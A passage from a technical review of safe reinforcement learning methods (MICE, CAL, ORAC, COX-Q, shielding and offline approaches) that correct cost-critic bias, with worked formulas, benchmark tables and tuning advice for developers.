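The cause of the bias is less certain than its direction. Gao, Ding and colleagues attribute it to the actor's search for low predicted cost, but their algorithms train cost networks that see only the state. Their actor learns about individual actions partly from recorded costs and, unlike TD3's actor, doesn't follow a critic's gradient with respect to the action. Undertraining may also contribute to the bias. Networks usually start with predictions near zero, and costs can't be negative, so an undertrained critic underestimates cost where there is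 real danger. The paper's appendix makes a similar point about random initial values in high-cost regions. This error should shrink as the critic trains on a settled policy, whereas the actor's preference for actions with underestimated costs would keep renewing the bias. The SAC-Lag result is more direct evidence that the actor's preference contributes, because SAC's actor does follow the cost critic's gradient.

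### MICE's memory of unsafe states

Gao, Ding and colleagues' own remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), raises the predicted cost near places where the robot has recently been in danger. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, and compresses each one with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distances between states. For every new state it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes an added cost,

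c_I = √( Σ K ), with K = ξ / (l² + ξ),

where l is the distance to a stored state and ξ = 0.001. If all ten stored states are identical to the new one, c_I is √10, or 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The algorithm then normalizes these values.

The cost target becomes

y_c = c + w c_I + γ Q_c(s′,a′).

The weight w (which the paper calls β) depends on the measured bias. After the n-th update, it changes to

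w ← max( 0, γⁿ (w − α × bias / c_I) ),

where α is the learning rate and the bias is the critic's prediction minus the true value. Since the true value is unknown, the algorithm substitutes the discounted cost of trajectories that the current policy has just produced. Underestimation makes the bias negative, so w rises and lifts the next target. The factor γⁿ shrinks the weight over time. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth.

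The paper proves that a version with finite tables converges to the correct costs, under much the same conditions as clipped double Q-learning. The proof needs the added cost to fade to zero, after which MICE is an ordinary cost critic. It therefore doesn't show how well the memory corrects the bias while it is active. A second theorem limits the cost after one policy update to

d − I + √(2φ) γε / (1−γ)²,

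where I is the expected discounted total of the added costs, φ limits how far the policy may move, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The term I makes this limit lower than CPO's. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, however, the last term is about 1,400ε. An ε of just 0.1 allows a cost of 140 above the rest of the limit, on a budget of 25, so the theorem provides no practical safety guarantee.

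The MICE experiments cover four navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard suite of simulations with hazards and boundaries, and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six seeds and a cost budget of 25. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the budget much less than the competing methods, with similar or better returns. On the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training. On HalfCheetah, one of the running tasks, PID Lagrangian earned a higher return than MICE but broke the speed constraint to do it.

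Gao, Ding and colleagues also replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This fits the earlier point about slopes, since a constant added everywhere raises the estimated cost of every action equally and doesn't help the actor identify which movements lead into a hazard. A useful correction has to raise the estimated cost of dangerous actions more than that of safe ones. The twin-critic maximum does this only if the critics disagree more about the dangerous actions.

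### The maximum as a competing method

In the same paper, Gao, Ding and colleagues tested the twin-critic maximum directly. They trained two separate cost networks, used the larger output and combined it with PID Lagrangian. They compared this with MICE on two Safety Gym tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, in which a simple robot or a two-wheeled car drives to a series of goals among eight randomly placed hazards.

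The maximum reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. MICE's estimates were closer to the true costs, and its policies kept to the budget better. The paper reports these results only as training curves, which don't give a reliable figure for how much of the underestimation the maximum removed.

Gao, Ding and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to the slow adaptation of neural networks, which leaves the two critics' errors correlated. This is plausible, since taking the maximum raises the estimate less when the errors are correlated. But the paper doesn't report the correlation, and there is at least one other possible cause. Both networks may be too low by the same amount because they lag behind the policy's real costs. The larger prediction is then too low as well, even if the remaining errors are independent. More varied critics would reduce the bias caused by correlated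 errors, but not the bias caused by this shared lag.

The comparison also favours MICE for a reason unrelated to its memory. MICE adjusts its weight using measured costs from the current policy, which give direct feedback on its bias, while the twin-critic version applies a fixed rule without that feedback. A fairer test would use the same measurements to adjust how far the twin-critic estimate moves from the mean toward the maximum, or beyond it.

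The researchers were testing the maximum as a rival to their own method, so they had little reason to tune it carefully. Their finding that it reduced the bias is therefore more convincing than their finding that it fell short. Both findings come from only two similar tasks and an on-policy algorithm. They don't show how the maximum performs in TD3 or SAC, where the actor follows the cost critic's gradient and the critics bootstrap from old data.

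Gao, Ding and colleagues also claim that the memory prevents the agent from forgetting dangerous states and returning to them. The design partly supports this, but the memory holds only unsafe states from the previous round of data collection. If the agent avoids a hazard for a whole round, the memory no longer includes that hazard.

If a cost critic is still biased after a developer adds a maximum, the developer can find out why by recording the average gap between the two critics and the bias against measured costs. Taking the maximum raises the estimate above the critics' mean by half the gap. If the critics predict 18 and 20 for a policy with a measured cost of 26, the maximum adds only 1 to their mean of 19, and the remaining underestimate of 6 comes from an error that both critics share.

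## Making cost estimates cautious without stopping learning

If the larger of two cost predictions is still too low, a developer can raise the estimate, for example by adding several times the critics' disagreement to their mean. Violations then become rarer, but some safe policies look unsafe. Suppose the budget is 25 and the estimate exceeds every policy's true cost by 3. Policies with a true cost between 22 and 25 appear to exceed the budget, so the algorithm avoids them. The robot then ends up with a less rewarding policy if the most rewarding safe one has a true cost of 24, but the extra caution does no harm if that cost is 15.

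Caution can also sustain itself, as pessimism about reward does, because a robot that avoids a route never records what the route really costs.

### CAL's upper bound

Wu and colleagues designed CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian) with this trade-off in mind. Having found that SAC-Lag's critic predicted far too little cost, they replaced its estimate with an upper bound from an ensemble of cost critics:

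Q_upper = mean + k × standard deviation.

The critics have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their starting weights. The earlier predictions of 22 and 28 have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 3, using the number of critics as the divisor in the variance. The table also gives the value of λ after one update from 1, with a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.1.

| k | Cost estimate | New λ |
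|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 28 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 31 | 1.60 |

At k = 1 the estimate equals the maximum. If the policy's true cost is 26, λ should rise to 1.1, and k = 0.5 comes closest to that value here.

With more than two critics, k = 1 no longer gives the maximum. CAL uses four or six critics and sets k to 0.5 on all tasks but one. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, this setting raises the estimate by 0.40σ to 0.43σ on average, which is less than the 0.56σ from taking the maximum of two critics.

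CAL also bootstraps each cost critic from its own target network with no upward adjustment, and uses the upper bound only when updating the actor and λ, so the adjustment doesn't accumulate from state to state. In the earlier example with a discounted budget of 2.5, taking the maximum inside the target added 0.0056 per step, which built up to 0.56. Applying it once outside the target would add only 0.0056. Separate targets also avoid a problem that Ghasemipour and colleagues found with shared targets, which can turn a penalty into a bonus.

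The upper bound can still be too low. Early in training on PointButton2, a task in which a simulated robot has to press the correct button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles, the bound did not exceed the measured cost. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely costs occur in that task. Critics trained on few costs may all predict values near zero, so k multiplies a disagreement that is also close to zero.

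### The augmented Lagrangian

With a fixed k, the safety margin lasts as long as the critics disagree. CAL's second component is meant to reduce that disagreement by keeping the policy steady near the budget. It adds a quadratic penalty to the actor's objective:

Q_r − λ (Q_upper − d) − (p/2) (Q_upper − d)².

Here p sets the strength of the penalty (the paper calls it c). If the estimated cost is below the budget by at least λ/p, the actor maximizes Q_r alone. In the actor's gradient, the change amounts to replacing λ with

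λ̃ = max( 0, λ + p (Q_upper − d) ),

where Q_upper is an average over the training batch.

With λ = 1, a budget of 25 and CAL's most common setting, p = 10, an estimate of 25.05 raises the weight on cost to 1.5, while 24.95 lowers it to 0.5 and 24.9 lowers it to zero. The ordinary multiplier, with a step size of 0.1, would need 100 updates at 24.9 to fall from 1 to zero. The penalty therefore corrects the policy quickly when its cost exceeds the budget. It also stops a large λ left over from earlier violations from driving the cost down further than necessary.

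A steadier policy collects more data about the behavior it will end up with. The cost critics' estimates for that behavior then get closer together, the upper bound falls toward the true cost, and policies whose estimated cost had been too high become available again. Wu and colleagues proved part of this argument. In a continuous-time version of the algorithm, and for a large enough p, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ are changing always decreases near a locally optimal policy. The proof doesn't show that the critics' estimates get closer together, and even close estimates can share an error.

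Their measurements on PointButton2 and a speed-limited Hopper support the rest of the argument. The critics' standard deviation fell toward zero during training, and the upper bound approached the measured cost. CAL with k = 0.5 also had fewer violations and smaller swings in cost than a version with a much larger k and no quadratic penalty, so on these tasks steadier training improved safety more than a wider margin did.

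### CAL's ablations and benchmark results

Raising k generally lowered the cost during training and in tests, but too high a value limited the reward. With k = 0, violations increased significantly, and on PointButton2 and CarButton1 (a similar task with a two-wheeled car) the final policy never met its budget. Without a penalty, cost and reward fluctuated so much that both got worse, while a very large penalty strength p slowed the growth in reward. Adding critics generally lowered the cost, but ensemble size mattered less, except on the harder CarButton2 task.

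Wu and colleagues compared CAL with three off-policy methods on Safety Gym and on running tasks with a speed limit, using six seeds. The budget for each running task was half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached after a million steps. With limited data, CAL outperformed all three methods on every task. Its rewards were also comparable to those of the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million steps, although one of them reached higher rewards on several Safety Gym tasks. No on-policy method met its budget on every task.

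CAL made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, more than most of its competitors. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers trained the competing off-policy methods at 1, 10 and 20 updates per step on Hopper and PointButton2. More updates improved the competitors' rewards but not their compliance with the budget.

They also tested CAL on an advertising platform, where the policy bids for 47,244 advertisers and has to meet each one's target return on investment. The platform allowed only one policy update a week, so an unsafe policy would have run for a whole week. In the fourth week, CAL's bids produced higher total payments than the next-best method's (226 against 96 on a normalized scale) and missed the target less often (in 17.3 percent of cases against 19.5 percent).

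### ORAC explores with low cost estimates

A second way to limit the harm from caution is to apply it to the trained policy but not to exploration. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic). ORAC builds on Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which limits the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes rather than over all outcomes. With α = 0.05, the average cost of the worst 5 percent of episodes must not exceed the budget.

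ORAC trains its policy in the same way as WCSAC, but a separate policy collects the data. As in Optimistic Actor-Critic, the exploring policy shifts the mean action toward a high estimate of reward, and ORAC adds a low estimate of cost:

Q_lower = mean − β × standard deviation.

For cost predictions of 22 and 28, β = 1 gives a bound of 22, which is under the budget of 25, so the agent is more likely to try the action. If the action turns out to have a high cost, the new data raise the critics' predictions. ORAC computes this bound for each predicted quantile and then averages the worst ones.

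A small maze shows why this can help. The agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one, and the budget is 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there. If a guard appears in 15 percent of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget, but the worst 5 percent of episodes cost 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long path.

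WCSAC found the long path in 60 percent of its ten runs, and ORAC found it in 100 percent. When the guard appeared in 10 percent of episodes, WCSAC found the path in 30 percent of runs and ORAC in 80 percent. Some WCSAC agents took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that those agents overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough. Early agents got stuck in a corner of the maze until the researchers placed a small bonus on the long path.

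The gains were less clear in Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym. The table shows results for PointButton1 after 5 million steps, with ten seeds and a budget of 10.

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
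| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

Moving from SAC-Lag to WCSAC with α = 0.5 cut the average cost by two thirds and the reward by only 3 percent. Tightening α to 0.25 reduced the cost by another 2 but the reward by 29 percent. The differences in reward between ORAC and WCSAC are smaller than the variation between seeds, so they don't show that optimistic exploration recovers the lost reward. At α = 0.5, ORAC met the limit and WCSAC missed it. Both missed it at α = 0.25, where the limit applies to the worst quarter of episodes.

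McCarthy and colleagues also tested CityLearn, a simulated building that has to stay at a comfortable temperature through occasional power cuts, with a cost budget of 720 and α = 0.05. SAC-Lag earned a reward of −606 but exceeded the budget with an average cost of 773. WCSAC had an average cost of 623 and a reward of −1,418, while ORAC had an average cost of 630 and a reward of −1,299. ORAC's optimistic exploration recovered about 15 percent of the reward that WCSAC lost relative to SAC-Lag. Both cautious agents had little room left under the budget, because the worst 5 percent of their episodes had costs of about 700.

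ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration, as its developers acknowledge. The budget applies to the policy it eventually deploys, and data collection during training may exceed it.

### COX-Q limits exploration by predicted cost

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) try to keep data collection within the budget as well. Their algorithm, COX-Q, explores optimistically but checks each shift of the mean action in two ways.

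The first check concerns the direction of the shift. If the predicted cost is within the budget, COX-Q shifts toward higher reward. If it is over the budget, COX-Q starts from the direction that weighs reward against cost using λ. When that direction would lower the predicted reward or raise the predicted cost, COX-Q replaces it with the closest direction that does neither.

The second check limits the size of the shift. Suppose the predicted cost is 22, the budget is 25, and each unit of movement adds 6 to the predicted cost. COX-Q then moves at most half a unit. If the policy is already over budget and the shift would add more cost, COX-Q makes no shift at all. It also adjusts the maximum shift according to recently measured costs, with the aim of exploring less after overspending. (As printed, the paper's formula for this adjustment has the opposite effect, so anyone reimplementing it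 should check the sign.)

COX-Q adapts TQC for its value estimates, dropping the highest predicted quantiles for reward and the lowest for cost. For example, one cost critic might predict 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30, and another 20, 24, 28, 32 and 36. Their averages are 22 and 28, and all ten predictions average 25. Dropping the lowest prediction raises the average to 26.2, and dropping the lowest two raises it to 27.3. As with reward, dropping quantiles makes the estimate more cautious even if the critics agree, but the shift is larger where the outcomes themselves are more random.

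Li and colleagues found that dropping too many quantiles held back learning on five Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, where goals and costs are both rare, so they dropped none. For the actor and λ on these tasks, they instead used an upper bound based on the worst predicted outcomes. They used the truncated cost estimate in only one of their three sets of tasks, the speed-limited robots.

With ten seeds, COX-Q reached high returns on the speed-limited robots and nearly zero cost in tests, and its training cost stayed near or below the budget. The paper gives that budget as 5 per episode in one place and 25 in others. On the navigation tasks, with a budget of 10, COX-Q matched or exceeded the returns of the other off-policy methods, and its costs ended within the limit. Early in training, however, its critics underestimated cost and it exceeded the budget. The checks on exploration rely on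 these critics, so they give little protection until the critics' predictions are reasonably accurate.

Removing the exploration component made little difference on the navigation tasks, where the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of early steps. On the speed-limited robots, ordinary ORAC-style exploration raised the training cost, while COX-Q's checks kept it within the budget.

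The most detailed comparison used a driving simulator, in which the car had to overtake on a highway, cross an intersection without traffic lights, or turn at a T-junction. The cost budget was 0.01, and a collision added 10 to the cost. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm once for 512,000 steps and tested it in 2,000 episodes per scenario. "Training events" in the table are collisions and departures from the road during data collection.

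| Algorithm | Overtaking: training events | Overtaking: test collisions | Intersection: training events | Intersection: test collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy PID Lagrangian | 3,697 | 331 | 4,969 | 183 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,570 | 194 | 1,755 | 33 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 739 | 23 |
| ORAC with TQC critics | 3,215 | 97 | 3,589 | 18 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 1,123 | 12 |

COX-Q had about half as many test collisions as CAL, but CAL had fewer unsafe events during training in both scenarios. COX-Q had far fewer of these events than ORAC, which suggests that the checks on exploration help. Each algorithm was trained only once, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The researchers also used their own version of ORAC, because the original code was unavailable and they found no settings that made the original design stable.

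The researchers ran CAL with one update per step in all their experiments. In the original CAL experiments, the running robots' cost was their speed, which gives the critic information at every step. With a cost of only 0 or 1, 20 updates per step quickly made CAL too cautious and lowered its return. A developer who copies CAL's settings to a task with rare costs should therefore test fewer updates per step before changing k.

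### Checking actions after training

Caution can also wait until the policy is in use. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety check to an agent whose networks no longer change. The agent adapts to a new task only through its record of earlier episodes, which it receives as input. At each step, the shield subtracts the cost so far from the episode's budget. It then compares the remainder B with the largest prediction among several cost critics, Q_max, and gives each candidate action the weight

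exp( −max(0, Q_max − B) ).

Suppose 26 of the budget remains, and the two critics predict costs of 22 and 28 for one action and 21 and 25 for another. The higher prediction for the first action exceeds the remaining budget by 2, so that action gets a weight of 0.14, while the second keeps its full weight of 1. If these are the only two candidates, the shield picks the first 12 percent of the time. If it used the critics' mean instead, both actions would count as within budget.

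The shield discourages actions that exceed the remaining cost budget but doesn't forbid them. If every candidate exceeds the budget by the same amount, the weights are equal and the shield has no effect. A stricter version rejects every action that exceeds the budget, or takes the one with the lowest cost if they all do, and it performed about the same in most tests. Kwon and colleagues prove a limit on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step, but the limit depends on the errors of the learned models, and they don't claim that it guarantees safety.

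Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five tasks, with an existing safe agent, SCARED, as the base. On Ant, the average return rose from 248 to 324 and the average cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs than SCARED at first but lower costs by the second or third episode. On HalfCheetah, the average cost fell by 81 percent, from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell by 39 percent. The budgets for that task were spread evenly between 0 and 5, so SCARED's average cost was already below the average budget of 2.5. The shield therefore gave up much of that return for safety that the budget didn't require. The researchers suggest that prediction errors, which were largest on this task, made the shield too cautious.

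Checking actions against an inflated estimate is an older idea. Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced Conservative Safety Critics in 2020. Their critic uses conservative Q-learning to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and the agent draws new actions until it finds one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. Zhang and Guo (2025) point out in *Safety Modulation* that this method is for settings that allow no violations during exploration, whereas a cost budget allows some.

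### Cautious cost critics for fixed datasets

For agents that learn from a fixed dataset, two methods from 2025 raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions during training.

In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model to imitate the behavior in the data, then penalize the policy for departing from that model. Their cost critic uses conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed, which raises its predictions for the policy's actions. The algorithm then adds k standard deviations of an ensemble's predictions to the cost estimate. It maximizes reward when the result is well below the budget and minimizes cost when it is well above. In between, it combines the two gradients and removes the parts that conflict. With a budget of 25, a margin of 5 on each side and predictions of 22 and 28, k = 0.5 would put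 the policy in the middle range, while k = 2 would make the algorithm minimize only cost.

On four speed-limited robots, the method's rewards ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, where 1 is the best return in the dataset, and its costs were between 0 and 89 percent of the budget. Two competing methods had zero cost on Ant, but each had a reward of −1.01, far below that of the worst behavior in the data. One of them, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, was much too cautious on Ant but much too permissive on HalfCheetah, where its cost was almost fifteen times the budget. Guo and colleagues varied the budget and the strength of imitation, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of the cautious cost estimate.

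*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) marks actions as unsafe before they cause any cost. It scores each action by the largest discounted cost that follows within a limited number of steps. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, it marks actions up to roughly 14 steps before a cost of 1. A generative model produces more unsafe and unfamiliar actions. Training then pushes the predicted cost of all these actions above one limit and their predicted reward below another.

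Lowering the threshold extends the warning further back in time and marks more actions as unsafe. The table shows how this affected results on three tasks. Each entry gives the normalized reward, then the cost as a multiple of the budget.

| Threshold | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 (2.40) | 0.97 (4.50) | 1.21 (2.66) |
| 0.75 | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.83 (1.13) | 0.89 (1.22) |
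| 0.50 | 0.67 (0.02) | 0.86 (0.46) | 0.83 (0.07) |
| 0.30 | 0.62 (0.00) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.00) |
| 0.10 | 0.53 (0.00) | 0.29 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.00) |

On CarCircle, a threshold of 0.75 already met the budget, and lowering it to 0.50 reduced the reward by a third to avoid cost that the budget allowed. The other two tasks needed 0.50. At 0.10, the AntVelocity agent incurred no cost but earned no reward. Tao and colleagues use 0.50 as their standard setting. Across nine tasks, agents with this setting earned an average reward of 0.72 and used only 8 percent of the budget, so some of them could probably have earned more with less caution.

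### Guarding against overestimated risk

Zhang and Guo take the opposite approach and restrain the cost critic from predicting too much. Their algorithm, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization, adds a penalty on large predictions to the critic's loss:

(Q_c − y)² + ν Q_c².

The algorithm also caps the predicted cost at the budget d. It then multiplies each reward by a weight that stays close to 1 until the cost so far plus the predicted cost approaches d. The weight is zero when that sum equals d and negative when it exceeds d.

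The penalty in the loss can have a much larger effect than its size suggests. If the critic fits this loss exactly, each prediction equals its target divided by 1 + ν. A policy that costs 0.26 per step forever has a true discounted cost of 26 at γ = 0.99. Because the critic bootstraps, even ν = 0.01 makes it settle at

0.26 / (1 + 0.01 − 0.99) = 13.

A policy that slightly exceeds a budget of 25 would appear to use about half of it. A real network won't fit the loss exactly, but the calculation shows why ν needs to be checked against measured cost.

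The cap also means that the first action in an episode can lose its reward but can't be penalized, however dangerous it looks. The agent hasn't incurred any cost at that point, so the total can't exceed d and the weight can't fall below zero. Zhang and Guo report a better overall balance of reward and safety than several established methods achieve, but the case for capping predicted risk is weak where critics already underestimate it.

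### Choosing the degree of caution

A developer should first put the predictions and the budget on the same scale. For an episode of T steps, Li and colleagues convert the budget with

d = d_episode × (1 − γ^T) / (T (1 − γ)).

Their navigation tasks have episodes of 400 steps with a budget of 10 and γ = 0.975, which gives d = 1.0. The formula assumes that the cost is spread evenly over the episode.

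The next step is to run the frozen policy, as when checking a reward critic, and compare its realized discounted cost with the critics' mean and the cautious estimate.

| Observation | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| The mean is too low and the critics disagree | Raise k until the cautious estimate is slightly above the realized cost |
| The mean is too low but the critics almost agree | Drop low quantiles or correct the estimate with measured costs, because raising k will do little |
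| The cautious estimate is far above the realized cost, and reward is low | Lower k |
| The cautious estimate is accurate, but the policy stays over budget | Check how λ is learning before changing k |

If the realized cost is 26 and the critics predict 22 and 28, k = 0.33 is enough to raise the estimate to 26. If they predict 18 and 20, k must be 7, which would make the estimate far too high wherever the critics disagree more. It is reasonable to start with CAL's k = 0.5 and then test small changes on several seeds.

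The effect of k also depends on how the program updates λ. In CAL, λ depends on the cautious estimate, so raising k effectively lowers the budget. In OmniSafe, λ depends on measured costs, so raising k would mainly steer the actor away from actions on which the critics disagree.

Evaluations should count violations during training separately from those of the final policy. In the intersection test, ORAC had 18 test collisions and CAL had 23, but ORAC had almost five times as many unsafe events during training. A developer training in a simulator might accept that for a slightly safer final policy, but CAL would be the better choice for training on a real road.

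A low number of violations also means little if the agent doesn't do its task. In the overtaking test, ORAC had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99, so they looked equally safe. But ORAC ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 episodes, and COX-Q never did. Among the episodes that didn't time out, ORAC collided in 8.7 percent and COX-Q in 5.0 percent. Similarly, the competing methods on the speed-limited humanoid had almost no safety cost because none learned to walk fast enough to reach the limit.

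A developer can detect this by comparing the agent's return and cost with those of a policy that does nothing. Frequent timeouts, a largely unused budget and a return close to that of the idle policy suggest that the agent is safe only because it is inactive. Retraining it in a simulator with k = 0 shows whether caution is the cause. If the agent starts to move, k was too high, but if it still does nothing, the problem is more likely to be the reward critic, the exploration or an overly large λ.
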